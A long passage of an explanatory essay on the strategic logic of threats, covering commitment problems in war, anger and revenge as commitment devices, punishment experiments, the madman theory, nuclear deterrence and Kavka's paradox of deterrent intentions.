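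The army in this example burns more villages than it needs to. Burning just over a third of the accused villages, chosen at random, would still make it worthwhile for every village to comply, and would cut the share of innocent villages burned from one in ten to about one in thirty. If better informers accused 90% of guilty villages and only 2% of innocent ones, the army would need to burn fewer than one innocent village in 200. But it may not look for the smallest sufficient punishment, because it gives no weight to the villagers' losses.

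*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models deterrence when a government may not know who attacked it. Its main example is cyberwarfare. If one enemy attacks more often, it becomes the natural suspect, so the others can attack more safely. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken it. A government deters better if it can commit in advance to a rule for retaliating, though the best rule may call for less retaliation after some kinds of evidence.

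Better reasoning does little to prevent these mistakes, because neither the villages nor the army misjudged anything. A firm commitment can make them rarer if it limits punishment to what is needed for deterrence, or more common if it requires the threatener to punish on weak evidence.

### Promises nobody can enforce

A target may know what the threatener wants and still refuse because giving in would leave it weaker. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that the Winter War, which both countries wanted to avoid, may have happened partly because Stalin could not credibly promise to demand no more. Mytilene faced a similar problem when Athens demanded its fleet and walls, because losing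 them would have made the city easier to punish later.

A growing power has the same difficulty even if it demands nothing today. Two states share 100 this year and 1,000 over later years, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now but only 30% from next year on, and a war costs each side 20. If it attacks now, it can expect 750. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. After that, the other state, by then stronger, only has to offer it the 280 it could expect from fighting then. The declining state therefore attacks, because waiting would give it at most 380.

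Both states would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state 770 and the rising state 330 to war, from which the rising state can expect only 310. But next year the rising state would have a strong incentive to break the deal. Fearon thinks fears of this kind made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, because Russia was growing stronger and could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans.

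An advantage in striking first can also make peace hard to keep. If each state in the $100 example had an 80% chance of winning by surprise attack, such an attack would be worth $60 to either, and no split could give both that much. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes a war by itself, but it leaves fewer settlements that both sides would respect.

Disputes over things that cannot be divided raise a similar problem. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on advanced AI systems, Clifton imagines two countries that both claim a holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless it were somehow bound to do so. Powell (2006) argues that the same problem arises whenever the stakes are indivisible, so conflicts over them do not need a separate explanation.

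The remedy in these cases is a stronger commitment to promises. A rising state can sometimes provide one by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals make compensating gains. More information would not help, because both sides already understand the situation. Better reasoning would not help either, and might lead a declining state to see the danger and attack sooner.

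Whatever lets an agent commit to a promise may also let it commit to a threat. Clifton warns that partly improving credibility could encourage agents to threaten more often and increase the total losses from conflict.

### Incompatible commitments

Strong commitments are most dangerous when two sides make them without knowing what the other has done. In the law of accidents, the party with the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision is responsible for it. *The Art of Commitment* applies the idea to conflict, where the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other with the last chance to turn aside. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to decide whether to stop, but the enemy cannot turn back either if it has already burned its own bridge.

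The Effective Altruism Foundation compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 10, and each can secretly bind itself to punish the other unless it gets the whole prize. If only one does, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, they get 5 each. If both do, they carry out their threats and lose 40 each.

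A side does better by binding itself if the chance that the other side has done the same is below one in nine. If each side puts that chance at 5%, it expects to gain 7.5 by committing and 4.75 by holding back, so both commit and both lose 40. Each made the best choice given what it believed, and neither can back down.

The two sides would avoid the disaster if they learned each other's intentions before either had committed. But whoever sees the other's commitment first has to give way, so each side has a reason to commit early and avoid learning what the other has done. Stronger commitments make the problem worse because neither side can back down once the mistake becomes obvious. Clifton points out that even perfect credibility and openness would not solve the problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others will do.

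Better reasoning can help if it leads agents to make more careful commitments. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that each side could bind itself to punish the other only for rejecting a particular split. In the example, if each side committed one time in nine, each would expect about 4.4 from the original game, so both would do better with an equal split worth 5 to each. The scheme works only if they have the same split in mind. If one side has bound itself to accept no less than 6 and the other no less than 5, they will carry out their threats over a difference of 1.

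## Anger and revenge as commitment devices

Few people can sign a contract that forces them to carry out a threat, but most can get angry, and anger can commit them to it. Revenge takes time and money, may endanger the person who seeks it, and cannot undo the injury. A victim who considers only future gains will therefore often let an injury pass, and anyone who knows this can safely injure him again.

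The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions make threats believable. Another economist, Robert Frank, developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, explains that in Frank's account guilt stops people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish cheats however much doing so harms their own interests.

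### The herder and the thief

Suppose a thief gains 10 by stealing a herder's cow, and the herder loses 10. If the herder hunts the thief down, the herder loses another 15 and the thief loses 30. A calm herder accepts the theft, while a hot-tempered one goes after the thief and ends up 25 worse off. But a thief who knows about the herder's temper expects to lose 20 on balance and leaves the cow alone, so the herder loses nothing.

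His temper protects him only if thieves can see it. If a share m of thieves fail to notice it and steal anyway, he loses 25m on average, while a calm herder loses 10 every time. He is better off with the temper only if m is below 0.4.

A calm herder could also gain by pretending to be hot-tempered. A thief will steal if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below one in three, so angry displays stop deterring him once more than two-thirds of the herders who make them are bluffing. The herders who really are hot-tempered then lose 25 each time.

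Finally, the herder's anger deters theft only if little else provokes it. If the herder attacks 60% of thieves but also 40% of the neighbours who leave his cows alone, stealing adds only 6 to a neighbour's expected punishment, which is less than the cow is worth.

### Reading a temper

Researchers often study anger with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer is therefore a small act of revenge. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), proposers saw a written threat with a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. When the threat demanded 70% of the money, they offered more if the face was angry. The expression made no difference when the threat demanded an equal split, because that threat was believable anyway.

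The paper concludes that angry expressions are honest signals, but the experiment shows only that proposers believed them, and a bluffer could exploit that belief. *Predictably Angry* tested whether faces predict behaviour. The researchers photographed responders before telling them what game they would play, so the responders had no reason to look fierce. Independent observers then saw pairs of photographs, one of a person who had rejected a low offer and one of a person who had accepted. They picked out the rejecter more often than chance, but that is a modest standard for a herder who needs most thieves to recognize his temper.

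Shared rules partly determine what makes people angry. In Akerlof's *Anger and Enforcement* (2015), people excuse a violation if a "reasonable person" in similar circumstances would have done the same. This spares those who cause harm by accident, but it also rewards offenders who can invent a good excuse. Expectations may matter too. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a model in which anger and frustration make threats credible, and a threat's credibility depends partly on the threatener's own beliefs. Someone who expects others to treat him badly may be less frustrated when they do, and so less likely to retaliate.

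### Paying to punish free riders

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested Hirshleifer and Frank's idea on 112 students. The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens a round. Every token a student put into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. In half the rounds, students could punish one another after contributing. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and ten cost 30, and each point took 10% of the target's earnings for that round.

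Purely selfish students would neither contribute nor punish. In groups that changed every round, average contributions were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, they were 7.5 and 17.0. When punishment became possible partway through a session, contributions jumped before anyone had been punished, so the students evidently expected others to punish.

Students who expected to be punished for giving little were right. In the groups that stayed together, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, while those who gave close to the average received few. Students punished each other even in the last round, and even in extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice.

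Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. Their median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who imagined being the free rider expected the others' anger to reach 7. People may therefore fear anger without seeing an angry face. But the link to punishment is indirect, because these students were not the ones who had paid to punish.

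Anger may also protect victims more than it protects the group. In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, victims of unfair treatment punished the people responsible, but witnesses did not. The witnesses envied the unfair person's gains more than they resented the unfairness. This fits the 2013 argument by psychologists Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak that revenge evolved to deter people from harming the avenger again. They thought forgiveness evolved alongside it to save relationships worth keeping.

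### Whether punishers profit

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play a repeated game in pairs. In each round a player could help his partner at a cost to himself, take from his partner, or pay 1 unit to make his partner lose 4. The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21.2% to 52.4% in one version of the game and from 43.0% to 59.7% in another, but average earnings did not change significantly. The players who punished most tended to earn least, and in one version the five top earners never punished. Successful players usually responded to selfishness by being selfish in return.

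*When Punishment Pays* objects that punishment has little purpose in a pair, because a player can hurt a selfish partner just by ceasing to cooperate. In a larger group, ceasing to cooperate would hurt everyone, so members need a way to single out the free rider. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) gave some players more power to punish than their partners. Punishment still brought no extra benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

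A different limitation matters more for Frank's argument. The players in Dreber and colleagues' experiment were anonymous, and each new partner knew nothing about their past. A hot-tempered player lost money by punishing but could not build a reputation that would deter the next partner.

Punishment tends to lower a group's earnings at first and raise them later. Fehr and Gächter found that the option to punish cut earnings by roughly 40% in the first round, but by the last round it raised them by about 20% in stable groups and 10% in changing ones. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups that could punish initially earned less than groups that could only express disapproval. Earnings then rose steadily in the groups that could punish, while they fell in groups that expressed disapproval publicly.

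People can also teach one another to punish. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), successive "generations" of players received advice about how to play. In one series where punishing cost 1 cent, punishment died out by the fourth generation, then returned and settled at three to seven punishers per generation. A taste for punishment can evidently recover without genetic change, at least when punishing is cheap.

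### Revenge that cannot deter

People seem to punish according to what an offender deserves, even though they often say they punish to deter. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson's *Why Do We Punish?* (2002) found that 336 ordinary people responded strongly to how serious an offence was, but not to how often it happened or how likely the authorities were to detect it. Another 351 people expressed a strong preference for deterrence, yet the sentences they chose seemed to depend only on what the offender deserved.

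This is less of a problem for Frank than it may appear, because a victim who punished only when it would deter someone would spare the last thief he expected to meet, and that thief could take advantage of him. But people who punish whether or not it deters anyone will not follow Bentham's rule of punishing more severely when offenders are hard to catch.

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) tested whether people would take revenge even when it could have no deterrent effect. In a series of games, 111 men could entrust money to a stranger, who could return half of what he received or nothing. The men could then spend up to 5 Swiss francs to reduce the stranger's payment by two francs for every franc spent. In half of the games, the stranger would never find out about the punishment.

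The men still paid to punish strangers who had deliberately returned nothing. They spent less when a computer had made the same decision, so spite or a dislike of unequal payments cannot fully explain the punishment. They spent more when the stranger would find out, which suggests that they also wanted to teach a lesson. Afterwards, they rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 out of 5 on average and retribution at 1.75. Hidden revenge is a pure loss to the avenger, but one would expect some of it if injury provokes anger whether or not anyone will learn of the response.

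### Honour and feuds

In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that herders have particular reason to build a reputation for violence, because thieves can quickly drive off a herder's entire wealth and the law is often far away. They traced the high rate of killings over quarrels among white men in the American South to the herding peoples who settled there.

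Nisbett and Cohen ran an experiment with colleagues at the University of Michigan in which a man bumped into some students in a corridor and insulted them. A large man then walked straight towards each student. Southerners who had been insulted stepped aside when he was about three feet away, while those who hadn't stepped aside at nine feet. The insult made little difference to northerners. The experiment supports the idea that southerners were readier to defend their honour, but it cannot show that herding was the cause. If Nisbett and Cohen are right that it was, the habit has lasted among people with no herds to protect.

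A reputation for revenge is most dangerous when the other side has one too. Frank began his book with the Hatfields' massacre of some of the McCoys, a rival American family. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* calls the killing self-defeating because it led to revenge on the Hatfields.

Suppose each act of revenge makes the two sides lose a combined 45, as in the cattle example, and has an 80% chance of provoking another. A feud over a cow worth 10 will then average five acts of revenge and a combined loss of 225. If the chance is 90%, the averages rise to ten acts and 450. More reliable retaliation is better at deterring the first theft, but it also makes a feud last longer if deterrence fails.

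### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

A vengeful disposition can leave a person better off without making each act of revenge rational. The hot-tempered herder benefits from his temper as long as it keeps thieves away. Once someone has stolen his cow, he loses another 15 by taking revenge. He may recover some of that if other thieves hear what he did, but otherwise his temper has only added to his loss.

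The New York Review of Books found a paradox in Frank's claim that impulsive people do better for themselves than selfish calculators. The paradox largely disappears if we judge an impulsive disposition separately from the acts it produces. The philosopher David Gauthier rejected this separation, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on a version of Gauthier's view, which critics have seriously weakened, and examines how much of the theory holds without it.

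Derek Parfit gave a well-known example against views like Gauthier's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, and the robber's threats no longer work on him. It was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence, such as urging the robber to go ahead, is still irrational.

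Nobody chose human anger the way this man chose the drug. If evolution favoured anger because it protected our ancestors, anger may serve people badly now that they can call the police.

### Seeming mad

Political leaders have faked irrationality to try to get its benefits. *The Limits of the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2025) traces the idea to Machiavelli, who wrote in 1517 that simulating madness can be wise. Richard Nixon told an aide in 1968 that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war. His adviser Leonard Garment later told Soviet officials, on Henry Kissinger's instructions, that Nixon was paranoid and "capable of barbaric cruelty". Neither the Soviets nor the North Vietnamese believed it, and the United States eventually withdrew from Vietnam.

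*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first large statistical test of the strategy of seeming mad. It used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. McManus (2020) corrected a coding error that had affected some of the results. In the corrected data, other states were more likely to start military disputes with leaders who had such a reputation, especially a strong one. Across 759 disputes, targets were more likely to respond with force if the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation seemed to help only when the leader's country held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power.

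Leaders may also seem mad because they are already in conflict with many countries. McManus adjusted for how many disputes each leader had recently started, but this may not remove the problem. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence the result about who starts disputes.

McManus thinks that seeming mad often fails because it makes the target doubt that complying will keep it safe. Suppose a target believes that a sane leader would attack with a probability of 30% if it refused his demand and 10% if it complied. If he seems mad, those figures might rise to 60% and 40%. The target is more frightened, but complying reduces the risk by the same 20 percentage points. A leader who seems mad about a single issue can do better, because the target may believe that giving way on it will satisfy him. In 1938 Hitler persuaded some British officials that he was an extremist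 only about uniting ethnic Germans, and this helped him get part of Czechoslovakia without a war.

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, is somewhat more favourable to the strategy. In five survey experiments, he found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but did the leader significant political harm at home.

Donald Trump has often presented himself as unpredictable. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) argues that this is unlikely to get him better deals. Fortune (2026) argues that volatility without clear aims or limits no longer works, but makes an exception for limited ambiguity, such as leaving China unsure whether the United States would defend Taiwan. *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (Washington Examiner, 2026) says that Nixon used the strategy selectively and in secret,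 whereas Trump uses it openly and regularly. Each time Trump claimed that peace with Iran was near, more fighting followed, so Iran had little reason to expect that a concession would end the war.

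## Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the threat to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon wanted his enemies to believe that he was capable of barbaric cruelty. By then the United States had long had plans to kill hundreds of millions of people, and the officials who wrote them were neither mad nor pretending to be. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and most of their governments regard themselves as humane. They keep missiles, crews and lists of targets ready at all times, but hope never to use them. Each side's civilians are in effect hostages, although few of them think about it from day to day.

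### The scale of the threat

In the spring of 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, a consultant to the US Department of Defense, drafted a question for President Kennedy to put to his senior military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plans for general nuclear war. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), Ellsberg recalls expecting that the Chiefs would have no answer and would be embarrassed. But they promptly sent a graph showing deaths rising from 275 million at the start to 325 million after six months.

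A second reply added estimates of about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe if the wind carried the fallout that way, and at least 100 million in nearby countries, most of them neutral. The total was roughly 600 million, not counting anyone the Soviet Union might kill in return. The planners had also left out deaths from fire, because fire is harder to predict than blast or fallout. Ellsberg thinks including them would have raised the total to a billion or more.

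Burr (2023) reports an estimate drawn from the war plan of 212 million Soviet and Chinese deaths, lower than Ellsberg's 275 to 325 million for the same two countries, and notes that the documents behind Ellsberg's figure are hard to find. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes a July 1961 briefing in which Kennedy heard that a Soviet surprise attack would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright.

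According to Ellsberg, the American plan had the same list of targets whether the United States struck first or retaliated. The list included every large city in China, even if China had no part in the war. Staying out of the war would therefore not have protected Chinese civilians, and the plan could not have influenced China's leaders because it was secret.

Nuclear arsenals are smaller today but still enormous. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the stockpiled warheads. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

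No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic weapons each, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the treaty ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

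In November 2026 Trump met the Russian and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen. They agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that by December the United States was not negotiating with Russia or China.

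### Why anyone would retaliate

Once an attack has destroyed a country, retaliation cannot bring anyone back. The survivors would be killing millions of people to enforce a threat that had already failed. A government that expected them to realize this might think it could attack safely. In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg observed that threats are usually inherently hard to believe because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. A kidnapper's threat to kill his hostage is hard to believe for the same reason if he gains nothing by the killing.

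A threat on behalf of an ally is even harder to make believable, because the country making it is still intact and would risk its own destruction by acting. *The Art of Commitment* remarks that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted they would defend France. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites President Charles de Gaulle, who questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

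However, the threatened harm is so large that the threat may need very little credibility. Suppose a state would gain 10 by attacking and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. It does better not to attack if the chance of retaliation is above 1%, and the survivors' anger could easily make it that high. If the chance is only 0.1%, perhaps because retaliation would have to come from the victim's ally, the expected loss is 1, less than the gain of 10, and the threat fails.

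### Submarines, delegation and automatic launch

Missile submarines make it possible to retaliate after a surprise attack, because an enemy is unlikely to find them all, but they do not make anyone willing to retaliate. Each British prime minister writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. An enemy therefore has to allow for the possibility that the letters order retaliation, even if they do not.

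Another answer is to let more people give the order. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorized regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if he was unavailable or communications with Washington failed. Ellsberg learned that the commander in the Pacific had passed this authority further down, and that his links to Washington and to his own forces in the western Pacific each failed about once a day. Kennedy kept the policy, according to UMass Amherst's *Nuclear Weapons*. Delegation made retaliation more certain, but also made it easier for a confused officer to start a war. Because the policy was secret, it did little to persuade the Soviet Union that the United States would retaliate.

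A government can also leave less to human judgement. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". This was probably a bluff, but the Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that came closer to automatic launch. Once someone had switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

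That officer still had to decide, so Perimeter was only partly automatic. The Soviet government also kept it secret, which wasted much of its value as a threat. It may still have been useful because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch their missiles on an uncertain warning.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a fully automatic launch system would make a nuclear threat more credible. They asked 800 British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Some then read that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision himself. Others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch the strike automatically, and that Western intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on.

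Compared with people who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of a nuclear strike, if NATO crossed the line, 12.3 percentage points higher, and more of them strongly opposed crossing it (20% versus 10.9%). In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording, automation again made the threat more credible but had no statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line.

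The results were different among 117 members of the British Parliament. They put the chance of a strike at about 39% whether Putin or a computer was in charge, but they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down from a machine would be easier to justify.

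Automation also weakened assurance. In the first experiment, it raised by over 13 points the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO complied. In the compliance condition, p and q therefore rose by about the same amount, which should have given people no extra reason to comply. They still became more reluctant to cross the line, perhaps because they were reacting more to the overall danger than to how much their own choice would change it. The experiment also told people that the system was on, whereas a real government would struggle to prove that it had switched on such a system and could not override it.

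### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's best-known way to make a nuclear threat credible is to raise the risk of war without choosing to start one. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes his 1960 description of this strategy as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He compared it to two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in before that happens.

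Suppose a state gains 1 by winning a crisis, gains nothing by backing down, and loses 99 in a nuclear war. If it stands firm, there is a chance p of war, and otherwise the other side gives way. Its average gain is:

(1 − p) − 99p = 1 − 100p

No sane government would choose a war that costs 99 to win a prize worth 1. It might still accept a 0.5% risk of that war if it would win the prize whenever war was avoided, because it would gain 0.5 on average. The average gain is positive as long as the risk of war is below 1%.

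The other side can make the same calculation. If it values the prize at only 0.5, it will tolerate a risk of about 0.5%, so it should give way first as the danger grows. But neither side knows the other's limit, and each has a reason to let the risk rise a little further to find out.

A risk of war that is acceptable in one crisis becomes alarming when governments take it repeatedly. If each crisis carries a 1% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war through 50 crises is 0.99^50, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of war. Even at 0.5%, where every crisis is a good bet for the state, the chance of war over 50 crises is about 22%.

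The calculation also leaves out other people's losses. If a war would cause another 900 in losses for the rest of the world, and the state weighed these equally with its own, the highest risk it would accept would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

The danger has to be real for the threat to work. If leaders could always stop at the last moment, their opponents would wait for them to do so. Putting forces on alert, sending warships close to the enemy's and delegating authority can make a threat more credible because they make accidents more likely. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) point out that because a threat might fail or be carried out by accident, a careful strategist should threaten no more than necessary.

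They also built a numerical model of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. Their results suggest that the two sides came very close to the brink. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If that meant a one-in-three chance of losing 99, standing firm made sense only if winning was worth about 50. But Kennedy may not have seen the danger as a risk he had chosen to take, since much of it depended on Soviet decisions.

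### Eighty years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This record doesn't show how dangerous those 81 years were, although supporters of deterrence often treat it as proof that deterrence works. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 81 years would have been 44%. At 0.1% a year it would have been 92%, and at 3% only about 8%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high annual risk, but it is weak evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.1%, which imply very different risks over the next century.

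We cannot count the wars that deterrence prevented. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies that found less war and violence between nuclear-armed states, and later work that questions those studies' methods. Nuclear-armed states have still fought each other. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

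Two near misses occurred in 1983. On 26 September, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a computer error and did not pass on the warning. Later that year, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Soviet officials had been relying partly on a computer program meant to assess the risk of an American first strike, but they had fed it selective data that confirmed their suspicions.

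It is hard to say how close either incident came to war. Petrov's superiors might also have recognized the error. One could argue that both cases show the safeguards working, though in 1983 the safeguard was one man's scepticism, which a fully automatic system would have removed. More recently, American intelligence agencies at one point estimated a chance as high as 50% that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

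### Nuclear blackmail

Deterring an attack on one's own country is the easiest task for a nuclear threat, and forcing another state to give something up is much harder. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined over 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory and that using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the state that used them.

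*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, an Arms Control Association book review, reports that nuclear states succeeded in 20% of their attempts at coercion and other states in 32%. Nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time when their target had no nuclear weapons. These rates rest on few cases. Nuclear states had ten successes in about 50 attempts, so six more would have matched the other states' rate.

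Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in the same issue of the journal, finding that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to get their way in crises. He defended the result on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. His study covered a different set of crises and compared the sizes of arsenals, so both findings could be correct.

A second post on Duck of Minerva makes the more basic objection that counting successes ignores how much each state demanded. Suppose strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and each succeeds half the time. The strong states would still get three times as much. Similarly, the threatener in the earlier example used a crueller threat to demand more rather than to win more often.

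Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps have neglected the fact that states choose which crises to enter. A state that expects to lose can stay out, so those that enter tend to be evenly matched, and the winner is hard to predict. A nuclear advantage should matter more when the threat surprises the target. Their earlier paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time.

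Nuclear blackmail therefore seems to fail more often than it succeeds, which is consistent with the credibility problem. The success rates do not measure how much a state gains in bargaining from having nuclear weapons without explicitly threatening to use them.

### Kavka's paradox

Most people believe that if it would be wrong to do something, it is also wrong to intend to do it. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that deterrence is an exception. He imagined someone who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack, but only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many innocent people for no benefit, so it would be wrong. But forming the intention would probably prevent both the attack and the retaliation.

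When an intention is bad, it is usually because it leads to a bad act. Kavka argued that a deterrent intention, apart from any act it leads to, also makes the occasion for that act less likely. Suppose that without a threat there is a 10% chance of an attack that kills 50 million people. With the threat, the chance falls to 1%, but if an attack came, retaliation would kill another 50 million. The threat reduces expected deaths from 5 million to 1 million. If it only reduced the chance from 1% to 0.6%, it would raise expected deaths from 500,000 to 600,000.

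A good person may find it impossible to form such an intention. Kavka illustrated the difficulty in 1983 with a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You would get the money before the time came to drink, so you would then have no reason to drink it. Since you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Similarly, a leader who knows that retaliation would be pointless may have to become less scrupulous, or hand the decision to someone less scrupulous, to make the threat sincere.

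Gauthier would reject the paradox, since on his view of dispositions the retaliation would be rational too. That is hard to accept when retaliating means killing millions of people after the threat has failed. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez also rejected the paradox in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), but because they held that someone who is ready to kill innocent people under certain conditions already has a murderous intention, even if those conditions never arise. On this view, the intention is wrong no matter how many lives the threat saves.

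The theologian Paul Ramsey asked what we would think if people prevented road accidents by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. Drivers might become perfectly careful, but using the babies this way would still be wrong. Michael Walzer replied that the comparison exaggerates what deterrence does to its hostages, who can live normal lives, but his reply holds only while the threat works.

A government could try to avoid the problem by bluffing, since its enemies cannot read a sealed letter. But the crews have to be willing to fire when ordered, so a bluffing leader still relies on other people who intend to fire. If Kavka is right, the case for deterrence depends on how much it reduces the risk of war, which we cannot determine from the historical record.

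In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It held that if a particular use of force would be unlawful, so would a threat to use it, which is the legal counterpart of the principle that Kavka rejected. It concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the court's president broke the tie.

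The court also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence itself. The possible exception would be hard to apply to the American plan of 1961, under which a Soviet occupation of West Berlin could have led to a first strike whose fallout wiped out neutral Finland.

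## Cruelty as a means and cruelty as an end

The American officers who planned in 1961 to kill hundreds of millions of people wanted to deter the Soviet Union, and to win if deterrence failed. They probably did not want any of those people to suffer. Other cruelty is harder to classify as a means or an end.

Perpetrators' actions are better evidence of their motives than what anyone says about them, because victims and perpetrators both give unreliable accounts. Henderson, in *Unmasking Malevolence*, describes a study in which people took the part of the victim or the perpetrator in a story and then retold it from memory as if it had happened to them. The victims exaggerated the offence and the perpetrators played it down, and both distorted the facts equally.

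### Telling them apart

Someone who uses suffering to coerce people has reason to publicise it, to spare those who comply, and to stop if it fails or an easier method becomes available. Someone who wants the suffering itself may inflict it in secret and continue after he has won. By this standard, the Assyrian impalements at Amedi look like a means of coercion, because the king killed prisoners while the inhabitants could still submit.

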